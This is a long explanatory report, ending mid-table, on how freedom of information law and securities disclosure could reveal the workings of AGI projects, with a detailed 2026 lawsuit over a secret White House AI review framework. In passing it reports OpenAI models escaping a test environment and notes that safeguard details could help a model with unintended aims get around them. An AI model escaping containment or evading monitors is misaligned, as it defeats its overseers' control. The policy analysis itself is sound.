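# Freedom of Information Law and Securities Disclosure as Ways to See Inside an AGI Project

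## Who might hold AGI, and what outsiders would need to know

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as skilled people. Some writers set a higher standard. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) defines it as AI that matches or exceeds people in every cognitive area, so a system that outdid most lawyers and programmers but could not run a long laboratory project would not count. No rule obliges a developer to announce that it has met either standard. Companies train their models in private and use them internally before selling them, and they may choose never to sell the strongest. Outsiders then depend on information that comes out through legal requirements, court cases or the developer's own employees, and the legal requirements differ by type of organisation.

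In the United States, two bodies of law matter most. The Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), passed in 1966, lets anyone request records from federal executive agencies, subject to nine exemptions. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) enforces securities laws dating from the 1930s, which require companies that sell shares to the public to publish facts that investors need. Because FOIA does not apply to companies and securities law does not require agencies to report, a government takeover of a publicly traded AI company would end its securities disclosures and let the public request its records under FOIA, even if the same engineers went on training the same model on the same machines.

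### Four legal forms

The AGI holder, meaning the agency or company that controls the leading AGI effort, could take any of four legal forms.

An AGI project could be an agency programme, run by officials with money from Congress. An agency has to answer FOIA requests and questions from congressional committees. It usually also has an inspector general, an internal official who audits and investigates the agency and reports to its head and to Congress. But an agency can classify information about its work by formally marking it as damaging to national security if disclosed, which puts it largely out of the public's reach. The usual model for such a programme is the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. Hastings-Woodhouse cites a 2024 report by the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, that urged a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire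 AGI. Gibbons (2026) argues in *The Manhattan Project Mindset* that nuclear analogies are misdirecting AI policy.

The second possibility is a contractor that builds the system for an agency. The company keeps its own staff and premises, while the agency pays and may decide who can use the result. FOIA covers the agency's copies of the contract and of the contractor's reports, but generally not the files the company keeps for itself. The government could set up this arrangement without nationalising a company. Hastings-Woodhouse points to the Defense Production Act, under which the president can compel companies to accept contracts that serve national defence and can control the distribution of materials and facilities. An administration that used the act to corner the supply of computing power could in effect stop anyone outside its own project from training a frontier model, meaning one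 of the most capable of its time. Whether this use of the act is feasible, especially without approval from Congress or the courts, is contested. If it worked, an agency might make the important decisions while the public still saw a familiar company.

An unlisted company sells its shares only to selected investors. It must give them the information it promised by contract, but it has to tell the general public very little. Anyone can buy a listed company's shares on a stock exchange. Before first selling shares to the public, the company must file a registration statement (Form S-1) with the SEC, and afterwards it must report at regular intervals.

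These forms can overlap. A listed company can hold a classified contract, in which case securities law requires it to disclose information while secrecy law restricts what it can disclose.

### Who leads in December 2026

Every publicly known leading effort belongs to a company. Google's parent, Alphabet, has long been listed. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, went public on November 19, 2026, becoming the first major AI lab to be publicly traded, according to ABC News' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). It was first only among companies whose main business is AI, because Elon Musk's xAI had reached the market some months earlier as part of the rocket company SpaceX. The two merged early in 2026, SpaceX sold shares to the public in June, and the lab took the name SpaceXAI in July, according to Moon's *xAI is now officially known as SpaceXAI* (2026). The difference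 matters because a listed group reports on its whole business, and an AI lab inside it can take up a small part of those reports.

OpenAI is not yet publicly listed. It confidentially filed preliminary papers for a listing in June 2026 (ABC News, *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO*, 2026). In September its chief executive, Sam Altman, ruled out going public in 2026. He gave safety as a reason and said that "right now would be an ill-advised moment" (Estrada, *OpenAI's IPO wait grows longer as AI safety fears mount*, 2026). The company now plans to list in 2027.

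OpenAI is an unlisted company, so the public has only a rough idea of the size of its business and no means of checking it. In early December 2026 the *Wall Street Journal*, relying on anonymous sources, put its annualised revenue at roughly $50 billion, about a fifth below the company's own expectations. Another outlet reported that the company expected to burn through $45 billion in cash over the year. Forlini (2026), who collected these figures in *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2's disappointing debut*, warned that leaked numbers from highly valued AI startups often rest on the companies' own measures instead of standard accounting. "Annualised revenue" may be extrapolated from a quarter's income, a month's or even a single day's, and OpenAI declined to say how it calculates the figure.

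No US government programme to build AGI is publicly known. The nearest thing is the Genesis Mission, which the White House announced in November 2025 and the Department of Energy leads. Its stated aim is to use AI to double scientific productivity within a decade (Zhang, *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*, 2026). The plan is to join the national laboratories' supercomputers, scientific data and AI into a single system (Department of Energy, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2024). The mission's cost is $5 billion, and several agencies are contributing (Washenko, *US outlines its $5 billion Genesis Mission to boost science with AI*, 2026). The first year's portfolio came to 297 projects (Department of Energy, *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence*, 2026).

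The Genesis Mission is a large research programme, but its stated purpose is to apply AI to science, and it relies on companies for much of that AI. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Nvidia and others have contributed AI tools and computing credits worth $2.4 billion (Wilkinson, 2026, *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits for Genesis Mission*). Genesis is therefore part agency programme and part partnership with suppliers, and nothing public suggests that its AI is more advanced than theirs.

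A classified effort could still exist. Its managers would try to leave no public trace, so the lack of one is weak evidence against it. The scale of the task is somewhat stronger evidence, because frontier training takes many chips, a lot of electricity, and researchers whom others would notice were missing from the companies. The companies' ownership could also change. In *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations*, Ackerman (2026) calls on the American left to nationalise the AI companies, which he describes as embedding themselves in the security state.

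### Two distinctions

Under FOIA, agencies disclose records when someone requests them. Requesters choose the subject, but they have to suspect that something is there before they ask, and then they have to wait. A company filing a registration statement must disclose information without being asked, but the rule-writers chose the subjects, and a matter they did not foresee can go unreported for years.

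Developers can comply with new AI rules and still tell readers little. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier AI, requires developers to assess catastrophic risks from their internal use of models and to submit summaries every quarter. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI asks for a description of how a model has been used, including in the development of other models. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) points out that neither specifies what developers should reveal about the models they run internally.

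Disclosures also differ in their audience. Some information goes to the public, and some goes only to a closed audience, such as a regulator, a congressional committee or a court. SEC staff can read the draft OpenAI filed in June, but journalists, rivals and ordinary investors must wait until the company decides to go ahead with a listing. Closed audiences often see more than the public ever will, and they have powers the public lacks. A regulator can impose fines, and a committee can hold up a budget. The public has to trust them to use those powers, usually without seeing the same information.

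The two distinctions cut across each other, as these examples show.

| | To the public | To a closed audience |
|---|---|---|
| On request | Records that an agency releases under FOIA | Documents that one side in a lawsuit compels from the other, under a court order that keeps them confidential |
| By duty | The registration statement of a company about to sell shares | A draft registration statement under SEC review; the quarterly risk summaries under SB 53 |

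Employees who speak out do not fit the table, because they choose their own audience and often act without a request or a rule that specifies what to report.

### Seven questions

Charnock and colleagues propose a list of what developers should disclose about the capabilities, usage, safety mitigations and governance of the models they use internally. They are mainly concerned with whether those models are safe. Someone who also worries about power would want to know about the holder's money and its agreements with outsiders. Together, these concerns can be reduced to seven questions, which apply to an agency as well as to a company.

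1. What can the strongest unreleased system do? The products on sale may lag well behind it. A good answer would include scores on tests of AI research ability and would say how far the system outruns public models in fields such as hacking. Developers can answer this if they want to: Anthropic published detailed test results for its Mythos model, including a significant leap in hacking ability, before releasing it.

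2. What is it used for? Charnock and colleagues single out "privileged tasks", among them AI research, the production of training data and the upkeep of the developer's core systems. A faulty or compromised model in one of those jobs could poison the training of its successors. They would also have developers say whether models typically work without human steering for seconds or for days, and what share of the changes to the training process a human expert reviews.

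3. Who can command it? An outsider would want the approximate number of people with access, their seniority, and which uses are off limits even to them. In an agency the answer might include political appointees.

4. What has gone wrong? This covers accidents, misbehaviour by models and safeguards that failed under test. Insiders do not always know the full answer themselves. David Rein, who works for the independent evaluator METR, spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new vulnerabilities.

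5. What money and computing power does it consume? The total gives the scale of the effort, and the split is at least as informative. A developer that shifts computing power from its customers to its own internal models may well be handing more of its research to AI. Charnock and colleagues suggest publishing the share as a monthly average.

6. What agreements bind it to governments or other firms? A contract can give an agency early access, a veto or exclusive use. The Genesis contributions are public, at least in outline. An agreement under the Defense Production Act might not be, and without it an outsider could mistake a contractor for an independent company.

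7. Who decides on release? It might be a chief executive, a board, a cabinet secretary or the president. For a government-run project, Hastings-Woodhouse recommends a board of technical experts to which Congress would give binding authority over key decisions, such as whether to train a new model or widen a system's permissions. The decision to keep a system back matters too, because the holder can go on using it when nobody else can.

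### Power and secrecy

Anyone who has tried to seize power, or to keep it unlawfully, has needed many helpers, some of whom refused or talked. AGI could do much of the helpers' work. Charnock and colleagues list the concentration of power within labs, and the misuse of internal systems by insiders, among the concerns that internal deployment raises. The danger remains under public ownership, and Hastings-Woodhouse wants a government project to have detailed response plans for "internal power grabs". The seven questions bear on this danger. Suppose a dozen people alone control a system far stronger than anything on sale, most of the holder's computing power goes to work that nobody outside can name, and an unpublished agreement ties the holder to the president's office. Each of these facts might have an innocent explanation, but legislators, judges and voters could not ask for it if they did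 not know the fact.

Secrecy still has serious defenders. Hastings-Woodhouse cites a RAND report which found that, without government help, it may be impossible to stop a determined state from stealing a model's weights, the numbers produced by training that are needed to run a copy. Charnock and colleagues accept that details of safeguards could help attackers, or a model with unintended aims, get around them, and that news of a large shift of computing power to internal use could spur rivals to speed up. They think developers can manage most of these risks by publishing summaries and giving the sensitive details to regulators and trusted third parties. That seems right for details of how safeguards work, but it is a weaker answer for who commands the system and what agreements bind it, because the officials who receive the confidential version may be parties to the agreement.

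## How a freedom of information request works and where it stops

A researcher who wants to know what a federal agency found when it tested an unreleased AI model can request the test reports under FOIA. She need not be American or give a reason, although intelligence agencies may refuse requests from foreign governments and their representatives. She must describe the records well enough for an official to find them and send her request to the right office, because each agency handles requests for its own records. The Department of Justice's *2025 Annual FOIA Report Summary* (2026) counts 117 agencies subject to the act in fiscal 2025, which ended in September 2025.

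### Who has to answer

The act applies to the cabinet departments, the armed services, government corporations, independent regulators and most of the rest of the executive branch. That includes the CIA and the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications. The act does not apply to Congress or the federal courts, so the researcher cannot use it to get a congressional committee's notes on a briefing about a model.

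The act covers only part of the White House. In 1980 the Supreme Court ruled that it does not cover the president's immediate personal staff or any unit whose only job is to advise and assist the president. A federal appeals court ruled the same way on the National Security Council in 1996. The president's closest advisers could therefore decide who may use a government AGI system without creating any records that the public can request, unless they send copies to a department.

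The law also does not cover most private contractors. A document is an agency record if the agency created or obtained it and controls it when the request arrives; a right to obtain it is not enough. In another 1980 case, the Supreme Court refused access to raw data held by government-funded medical researchers, even though the agency could have demanded the data. So if a company tests a model under contract and sends the agency a ten-page summary, a requester can ask for the summary, but usually not the transcripts on the company's servers. The agency may also withhold parts of the summary under Exemption 4, which protects companies' confidential business information.

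### From request to courtroom

The agency has 20 working days to decide whether it will comply, or 30 in unusual circumstances, such as when it must consult another agency. By then it should tell the requester what it intends to release and withhold, though the records can follow later. An agency that misses the deadline pays no fine, but the requester can then sue without first appealing within the agency.

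She can ask for expedited processing, which moves her request ahead of others, if she shows a compelling need. The need must be either a threat to someone's life or safety or, for journalists and others whose main work is informing the public, an urgent need to report on government activity. The agency should decide within ten calendar days. In fiscal 2025 agencies met that deadline for 91% of 77,737 such applications, but the slow remainder raised the average to 25 days. Courts rarely make agencies move faster. FOIA Advisor's *Court opinions* (2026), a running digest of rulings, describes an April 2026 case in which a watchdog group wanted Justice Department training documents before a former attorney general testified to Congress. The judge accepted that the documents would be highly relevant to the testimony but refused to order their release in time, partly because the group had not shown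 that it qualified for expedited processing.

Officials must then make a reasonable search, though it need not be perfect. FOIA gives access to existing records and does not require officials to create new ones, so a question such as "how capable is the model?" may produce nothing where a request for "evaluation reports dated January to June 2026" would succeed. Officials then black out whatever they consider exempt. They must release any non-exempt part they can reasonably separate from the exempt material, as the U.S. District Court for the District of Colorado (2026) restated in March. Under most exemptions, they can withhold information only if they also foresee actual harm from disclosing it.

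Agencies closed about 1.6 million requests in fiscal 2025. They released everything in 9.5% of cases, released part of the material in 37.7%, and withheld everything under exemptions in 3.2%. Most of the others ended for procedural reasons or because the agency reported no records. A "partial" release can be anything from a nearly complete report to a few legible words. Full release has become rarer. The rate was 16% in fiscal 2023 and 12% in 2024, according to the Brechner Freedom of Information Project's *FOIA requests, denials, backlogs, delays, costs surge in FY 2024*.

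A dissatisfied requester can appeal to the head of the agency. Appeals took an average of 94 days in fiscal 2025, and 195 days at the Defense Department.

After that she can sue in a federal district court, where the agency must justify what it withheld. Judges decide most of these cases on paper, from sworn statements by officials. The agency usually files a Vaughn index, which lists each withheld record and the exemption claimed for it without revealing the record's contents. An entry might read: "Memorandum, 14 pages, March 3, 2026, testing division to deputy secretary, results for unreleased model; withheld in full, Exemptions 1 and 5." Even without the memorandum, the researcher would learn from this entry that the tests took place, when they did, and how senior the recipient was.

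The judge may also read the records in private, which lawyers call in camera review. In a March 2026 case about a background-check system for gun buyers, a judge rejected a claim of lawyer-client confidentiality for two documents after reading them this way, because they contained no confidential exchange with a lawyer.

### Exemption 1: classified information

Exemption 1 covers information that officials have properly classified under an executive order in the interest of national defence or foreign policy. A July appeals court ruling by Judge Millett (2025), in *Project for Privacy and Surveillance Accountability, Inc. v. DOJ*, sets out the rules for classifying information under the 2009 order. Only the president, the vice president, designated agency heads and officials, and people they delegate the power to can classify information in the first place. The classifier must conclude that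 disclosure could reasonably be expected to damage national security, and must be able to identify or describe the damage.

The order also limits classification to certain subjects, including scientific and technological matters related to national security, and the capabilities or vulnerabilities of systems. These easily cover a report that a model can break into a power company's network, but not one on how well it answers questions about pensions. Officials may not classify a record to conceal lawbreaking or avoid embarrassment, but they may classify one after someone has requested it if a senior official takes part in the decision.

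In 1974 Congress gave judges strong powers to check such claims, telling them to decide classification disputes afresh and allowing them to inspect the documents. In practice, judges give an agency's sworn statement "substantial weight", as FOIA Wiki's *Exemption 1* explains, and the agency is likely to win if the statement is plausible and reasonably specific and nothing in the case contradicts it. The argument for deference is that a judge sees only a few documents, while the agency tracks what adversaries know and want, and that no later ruling can undo a disclosure. The drawback is that the party with something to hide supplies almost all the evidence.

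Perlin (2020) tested whether the quality of that evidence matters. In the cases she studied, courts upheld the government's Exemption 1 claims 76.2% of the time even when its submissions were substandard, and better submissions made no statistically significant difference to the outcome. This suggests that an agency risks little by explaining its claims poorly. The 76.2% figure covers only substandard submissions, so it does not show how often courts reject security claims overall.

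Agencies do sometimes lose in court. *Court Orders FBI to Release Withheld Information* (Federation of American Scientists, 2012) describes a case won by a woman without a lawyer, who wanted the FBI's records on her late father. The judge read the withheld pages and found that some of the information was unclassified or already declassified. That same year another judge ordered the US trade representative to release a one-page classified memo on the meaning of a phrase in trade talks, but an appeals court reversed the order in 2013. If judges hesitate to release a trade memo, a requester is unlikely to get a current report on a model's hacking ability.

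An April 2026 ruling closer to AI policy concerned a law firm's request for final proposals to add foreign companies to the Commerce Department's export-restrictions list. The judge let the department withhold them under Exemption 1, in part because they could reveal "strategic insights" into how the government makes national security decisions. The department could make much the same argument for withholding a report comparing American and Chinese AI models.

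### Exemption 3: secrecy under other statutes

Exemption 3 applies where another statute forbids disclosure or sets particular criteria for withholding. The agency has to show only that the statute qualifies and that the record falls within it, and does not have to predict any harm. The judge in the export case added that an agency relying on this exemption does not have to separate out and release the harmless parts of a record.

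Several statutes in the Department of Justice's *Statutes Found to Qualify Under Exemption 3 of the FOIA* (2026) could apply to an AGI project. The last column of the table below gives their likely uses, which no court has ruled on.

| Statute | What it protects | Model evaluations it might cover |
|---|---|---|
| National Security Act of 1947 | Intelligence sources and methods | Tests of a model that collects or analyses intelligence |
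| National Security Agency Act of 1959 | The NSA's functions and organisation, and some information on its staff | Almost any evaluation the NSA runs |
| Central Intelligence Agency Act of 1949 | The CIA's organisation and functions, and its employees' names, titles, salaries and numbers | Records of who at the CIA tests or commands a model |
| Atomic Energy Act | "Restricted Data" on atomic weapons and special nuclear material | Tests of whether a model can help design a bomb |
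| A defence statute on technical data (10 U.S.C. § 130) | Certain technical data with military or space uses, held by the Defense Department | Performance data for a military model |

The breadth of the NSA and CIA statutes matters most, because "functions" can describe nearly everything an agency does. In March 2026 a judge applied an amendment to the CIA's statute retroactively and allowed the agency to protect its internal operations broadly. The request concerned how the CIA investigates misconduct by its personnel. A researcher asking how the agency had dealt with an employee who misused a powerful model would face the same obstacle.

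### Exemption 5: internal deliberation and legal advice

Exemption 5 lets an agency withhold a record even if it has no bearing on national security. It protects communications within and between agencies that an opponent in a lawsuit could not normally obtain. These include lawyers' advice, papers prepared for litigation, and drafts and recommendations that precede a decision. The reasoning is that officials will stop writing down frank advice if they expect it to be published. Protection for records of deliberation lapses after 25 years.

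A table of test scores is largely factual, so an agency should normally release it unless another exemption applies. The agency can probably withhold a memo urging it to delay a model's release, because the memo is deliberative. A draft evaluation is also protected. The Supreme Court held in 2021 that wildlife agencies could withhold draft opinions, even though they were the last the agencies wrote on a proposed rule, because the agencies had never treated them as final. An agency that tests a model, dislikes the results and never signs the report would have a strong argument for withholding it.

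Allegations of wrongdoing do not easily defeat the exemption. In *Arden Row Assets, LLC v. IRS* (2025), the Department of Justice summarizes an August 2025 ruling in a case where taxpayers accused the IRS, the US tax authority, of backdating the approval for proposed penalties and argued that this misconduct cancelled the exemption. The judge ruled for the IRS.

The closest case so far to a request for model evaluations also involves the IRS. Tax Analysts, a publisher, asked for the "data cards" of the agency's AI models, and the IRS argued that Exemption 7(E), which covers law-enforcement techniques, protected much of their content. The Department of Justice's *Court Decisions Overview* records that on October 14, 2026 the judge granted the agency's motion in part and denied it in part. Agencies therefore cannot count on withholding technical documents about AI in their entirety. But these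 records came from a civilian tax agency and were not protected by classification or secrecy statutes, as those of a military or intelligence system would be.

### Glomar responses and the mosaic argument

An agency can also refuse to say whether it has the requested records. This is called a Glomar response, after the *Hughes Glomar Explorer*, a ship at the centre of an alleged CIA operation in the 1970s. The requester gets no list of withheld documents, and the agency need not search for records.

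The 2025 case shows how much such a refusal can cover. A privacy group asked six agencies for records about surveillance involving 48 named current and former members of the congressional intelligence committees. In particular, it wanted to know whether officials had collected the members' communications or asked for their names to be revealed in intelligence reports. All six agencies gave Glomar responses, and the appeals court upheld every one. Millett reasoned that searching for records serves no purpose under FOIA if nobody may disclose the result. She also held that the fact that records exist can be classified, even though there is no document to mark as classified.

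The NSA defended its refusal by arguing that harmless facts can reveal a secret when an adversary combines them, which is known as the mosaic argument. In its official's example, if the agency said it had no intelligence on persons A and B but declined to answer about person C, readers would infer that C, or someone talking to C, was a target. A and B would also learn that their communications were safe. To protect C, the agency must refuse to answer about all three.

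The same reasoning applies to AI. An agency that admitted having no evaluations of five companies' models and then refused to comment on a sixth company's would reveal its interest in the sixth. Test dates, the number of testers and the computing bill might each seem trivial but together could show a rival how fast a programme was moving. The argument is sound up to a point, since intelligence analysts do work from fragments, but it can be made about almost any fact. A judge who cannot see the other fragments has no good way to tell whether the agency has a real concern or is making an excuse, and the court asks only that the agency's account be logical or plausible.

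Requesters can sometimes get around a Glomar response by wording the request differently. The privacy group argued in court that the agencies might hold general policies on surveillance of members of Congress, but the court rejected the argument because the group had asked only about named people. A request for an agency's rules on testing models would be harder to refuse with a Glomar response than one for its tests of a particular model. Requesters can also cite official statements. In 2013 an appeals court rejected the CIA's refusal to confirm or deny that it had records on drone strikes, because officials, including the president, had already acknowledged the agency's interest in the strikes. A court can occasionally inspect material privately, and in March 2026 a federal judge in New York stood by an order to do so in a Glomar case against the CIA.

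*Deep Secrecy* (Pozen, 2010) observes that secrets differ in how many people know they exist. A researcher who receives a Glomar response at least learns that her question touched something sensitive, whereas nobody will file a request about a programme that no outsider suspects. Agencies may go further with three narrow categories of law-enforcement and national-security records, treating them as outside FOIA and answering as if they did not exist. Four agencies did this 75 times in fiscal 2025.

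### Staff cuts and backlogs

Many requesters are still waiting for an answer, so their requests have not reached an argument about exemptions. Agencies received a record 1.7 million requests in fiscal 2025, 14% more than the year before, while the number of full-time-equivalent FOIA staff fell from 5,628 to 4,823. The number of overdue requests rose by 27% to 339,671.

Congress created the Office of Government Information Services (OGIS) within the National Archives as an ombudsman for FOIA disputes. OGIS's *The Freedom of Information Act Ombudsman 2026 Report for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) shows that staff fell by 16% and backlogs rose by 27% at 25 large agencies. Three of these agencies are obvious places to send a request about advanced AI.

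| | Full-time FOIA staff, fiscal 2024 to 2025 | Overdue requests, fiscal 2024 to 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Defense | 958 to 946 (−1%) | 21,436 to 30,476 (+42%) |
| Energy | 90 to 79 (−12%) | 1,629 to 2,277 (+40%) |
| Commerce | 89 to 66 (−26%) | 1,410 to 1,968 (+40%) |
| All 25 agencies | 5,085 to 4,272 (−16%) | 255,890 to 324,543 (+27%) |

Defense lost almost no staff and still fell far behind, so staff cuts cannot be the whole explanation.

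Across the government, a simple request took 49 days on average, up from 44. Agencies finished three-quarters of complex requests within 100 days. These figures make the system look faster than it would be for an AI researcher, because they mostly reflect the Department of Homeland Security, which handles about 60% of all requests. A request for model evaluations would probably require line-by-line review, perhaps by several agencies in turn. Adam Marshall, who has litigated requests for journalists for more than a decade, calls the act "broken" in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Pacing FOIA's Frontier*. He reports that simple requests to the Education Department took 171 days on average, and that many reporters now use FOIA only for projects with distant deadlines, such as books.

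The Energy Department, which leads the Genesis Mission, has tried to shrink its queue by closing requests. In August 2025 it told the National Security Archive, a group that collects declassified documents, that its request about military greenhouse gas emissions had turned up 92,823 pages. The group had three business days to narrow the request, or the department would treat it as withdrawn. The group counted 26 such letters from agencies in 2024 and 2025, and 18 of them threatened closure (*Clarify or Close*, 2026).

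That same month the department announced a broader plan to close any request filed before October 1, 2024 unless the requester wrote within 30 days to say they were still interested. *‘Still interested’?* (Northey, 2025) reports that the department blamed "vexatious requesters and automated bots". Watchdog groups objected in a letter that the plan broke both the law and the department's own regulations (POGO, *Energy Department’s “still interested” policy violates FOIA and OIP’s guidance*, 2025). One group, American Oversight, sued, and on August 5, 2026 a federal court in Washington struck the policy down. According to American Oversight (2026), the court held that an agency's failure to answer requests on time gives it no power under FOIA to impose extra conditions on requesters. The court also rejected the argument that the case became moot once the department promised to keep processing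 the plaintiff's own requests. The ruling prevented the mass closure of old requests, but the department still has fewer people to answer them.

### Should disclosure depend on a request?

David Pozen, a professor at Columbia Law School, argues in *Freedom of Information Beyond the Freedom of Information Act* (2017) that disclosure on request is a poor foundation for open government because what comes out depends on who asks. More staff would not fix that, in his view. Margaret Kwoka, a law professor who reviewed the article for Jotwell, a site on legal scholarship, adds from her own research that companies and people seeking their own files account for much of the act's use.

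Pozen also argues that FOIA burdens health, safety and welfare agencies more than security agencies. The former spend money and staff time on requests, and are embarrassed by what they release. Security agencies mostly avoid this burden because they can classify their records and judges defer to them. FOIA may even make their secrecy look legitimate, since a court has nominally checked it. This suggests that an administration wanting less scrutiny of its AI model evaluations would have an incentive to move the work from Commerce to the NSA, where requests would largely fail.

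Pozen would rely more on duties to publish, along with other channels such as leaks and congressional oversight. Columbia Law School's *Federal Judge Cites David Pozen's Paper on FOIA* reports that Judge Cornelia Pillard cited his article in a concurring opinion for the point that government transparency can come by other means.

FOIA already requires agencies to publish final opinions in cases they decide, certain policy statements, staff manuals that affect the public, and records that people have requested three times or are likely to keep requesting. FOIA offices more than doubled their postings under these rules in fiscal 2025. Most model evaluations would qualify only as frequently requested records, so somebody would usually have to ask for them first. Rules for judging models might qualify as policy. In October 2026 a federal appeals court partly revived a lawsuit that accuses FEMA,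 the disaster-relief agency, of deciding claims by "secret rules" and seeks to make it publish them.

Several replies to Pozen accept much of his diagnosis. FAS suggested that requests remain necessary for the records officials least want to release, even if they are a poor foundation for openness. That matters for AGI because a list of mandatory disclosures written today would omit whatever its drafters did not foresee. Kwoka wrote that Pozen's article had shaken her defence of FOIA but she was not ready to give up on requests. Her book chapter *Affirmative Disclosure* (2021) proposes publishing more by default, to relieve FOIA of the many requests unrelated to oversight.

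A duty to publish would also be limited by the same secrecy laws, since agencies may leave exempt material out of what they post. Congress could require agencies to publish a minimum even when the rest is classified, such as the number of models tested each year, but someone would have to check that they complied. *An Information Commission* (Kwoka, 2024) argues that the courts have failed to check compliance under the present act and proposes a new body to do it.

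## The 2026 request for the White House's rules on reviewing AI models

In August 2026 Protect Democracy, a nonprofit that campaigns against authoritarian government, used FOIA to ask four federal offices for the administration's rules for reviewing AI models before their release. Twelve weeks later the government withheld all 30 records it had identified. Protect Democracy had asked for a document that the White House had announced, and had excluded everything it knew to be classified, so the case is a fair test of what FOIA can reveal about federal control over frontier AI.

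### How the review rules came about

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 in private on June 2, 2026. According to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR, the order was a scaled-back version of a draft he had rejected on May 21, hours before he was due to sign it.

The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave agencies 60 days to develop a "classified benchmarking process" for measuring how well AI models can hack. The process includes a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model", and the NSA director decides which models cross it. Agencies had the same 60 days to design a voluntary framework with developers. Under the framework, a developer can ask whether a model is covered and give officials access to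 it for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners". The developer and the government together choose these partners, who get the model before the public does. The word "classified" appears in the clause on benchmarking but not in the one on the framework. Under another clause, the order cannot be read as authorizing compulsory licensing.

Ten days later, on the evening of June 12, the Commerce Department issued a mandatory order requiring Anthropic to suspend access to two models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, for all foreign nationals, including the company's own foreign employees. The order relied on export-control law. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) judged this legal authority plausible but the facts murky. Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply, according to Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026), and it cut off every customer to be sure of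 complying, as Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported. Mythos 5 came back first for a group of "trusted partners" whom the government did not name, and Commerce lifted all the controls on June 30.

The public learned of the directive from Anthropic. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) noted at the time that the government had not published it. An official did confirm to Bloomberg that Commerce had sent a letter. The episode also affects how to read the word "voluntary", because the companies discussing the framework that summer had just seen the government take a competitor's best products off the market.

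On July 14 the White House launched GOLD EAGLE, a clearinghouse required by the same order, in which agencies and companies share the software flaws they find and decide which to fix first. In its press release, the White House did not name any participating company, terms or legal authority. This sharing depends on legal protections in the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which were due to expire on September 30. A senior official admitted that without their renewal "this effort is fundamentally challenged".

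The White House announced on August 3 that the review framework was complete but would not describe its contents. An official told Axios that "just because things are unclassified" did not mean "we are going to broadcast them to everyone" (*White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, 2026). Officials went through the text with invited companies the next day. Forlini (2026) reported in *White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* that the White House had no plans to publish it.

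### The requests and the lawsuit

On August 7, Protect Democracy sent near-identical requests to the Office of the National Cyber Director, the Office of Science and Technology Policy, the Treasury and the Commerce bureau that runs export controls. The first two are part of the Executive Office of the President, but FOIA covers them because they do more than advise the president. *Freedom of Information Act Request for Records Relating to Federal Oversight* (2026) lists six categories of records: three on the framework (its text, the companies taking part or considered for it, and its legal authority) and three on GOLD EAGLE (its terms, companies and legal authority). Protect Democracy cited the June 12 directive to show urgency but did not request a copy of it.

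The group also asked for expedited processing, and no office granted it. Commerce and the Treasury missed the ten-day deadline for answering. The science office replied that the request had to be submitted another way, so the group resubmitted it on August 25. The cyber director's office wrote that it would need more than 20 days because of "limited resources". The office did have a backlog. The Office of the National Cyber Director's *Quarterly FOIA Report* (2026) for the third quarter of the fiscal year showed 144 overdue requests, though the office had received only 13 new ones and processed 110 in those three months.

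Protect Democracy sued in the federal district court in Washington on September 1, a few days before the ordinary limit of 20 working days ran out, so the immediate dispute was over speed. Its *Plaintiffs' Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2026) asked the judge to order faster processing before deciding the rest of the case. The group wanted the searches finished by September 15, and the records and a Vaughn index by September 30.

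Protect Democracy's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Plaintiff's Motion* (2026) gives the group's reasons for haste. Congress was about to decide whether to renew the protections GOLD EAGLE relied on. California's legislature faced votes on AI standards without having seen the federal ones. New models were appearing every few weeks, and each would pass through the review before anyone outside could examine the rules. The group also pointed to an incident in July, when OpenAI's models escaped a test environment, and argued that independent evaluators could not tell whether the government's review checked for such behaviour.

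Support came from both left and right. *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* (Gold, 2026) reported on a letter from more than two dozen organisations, including Americans for Prosperity, which favours small government, and Public Citizen, a consumer group.

The science office responded quickly to the lawsuit, handing over 132 pages by mid-September. Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, found nearly all of the substance blacked out. He could still learn that Michael Kratsios, the office's director, and Ethan Klein, the US chief technology officer, had taken part in the discussions.

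On September 15 the two sides told the court that Protect Democracy had narrowed its request to four categories: the framework's text, the legal authority for both programmes, the terms of GOLD EAGLE as given to AI companies, and documents identifying the trusted partners. The fourth replaced its request for lists of the companies taking part in each programme, so even a complete answer would not necessarily have shown which developers had agreed to let the government review their models.

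According to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*, the later refusal came despite an agreement struck in September. The group's lawyer, Deana El-Mallawany, had told Marcus that she expected an agreement on a production schedule. A schedule commits an agency to answer by a certain date, but the agency can still claim exemptions then.

### The letter of October 30

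The cyber director's office answered for all four defendants on October 30. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) describes in detail the letter and the accompanying Vaughn index, which Protect Democracy has posted. The government withheld 60 pages in full and said it could not separate out any part for release.

| Records withheld | Dates | Exemptions claimed |
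|---|---|---|
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", 7 pages | July 31, 2026 | 1 (classified), 3 (other statutes), 5 (internal deliberation and legal advice) |
| Draft executive order on AI security, 7 pages | May 24, 2026 | 5 |
| 28 messages to AI labs identifying trusted partners, 46 pages | June 25 to September 17, 2026 | 1, 3, 4 (confidential business information) |

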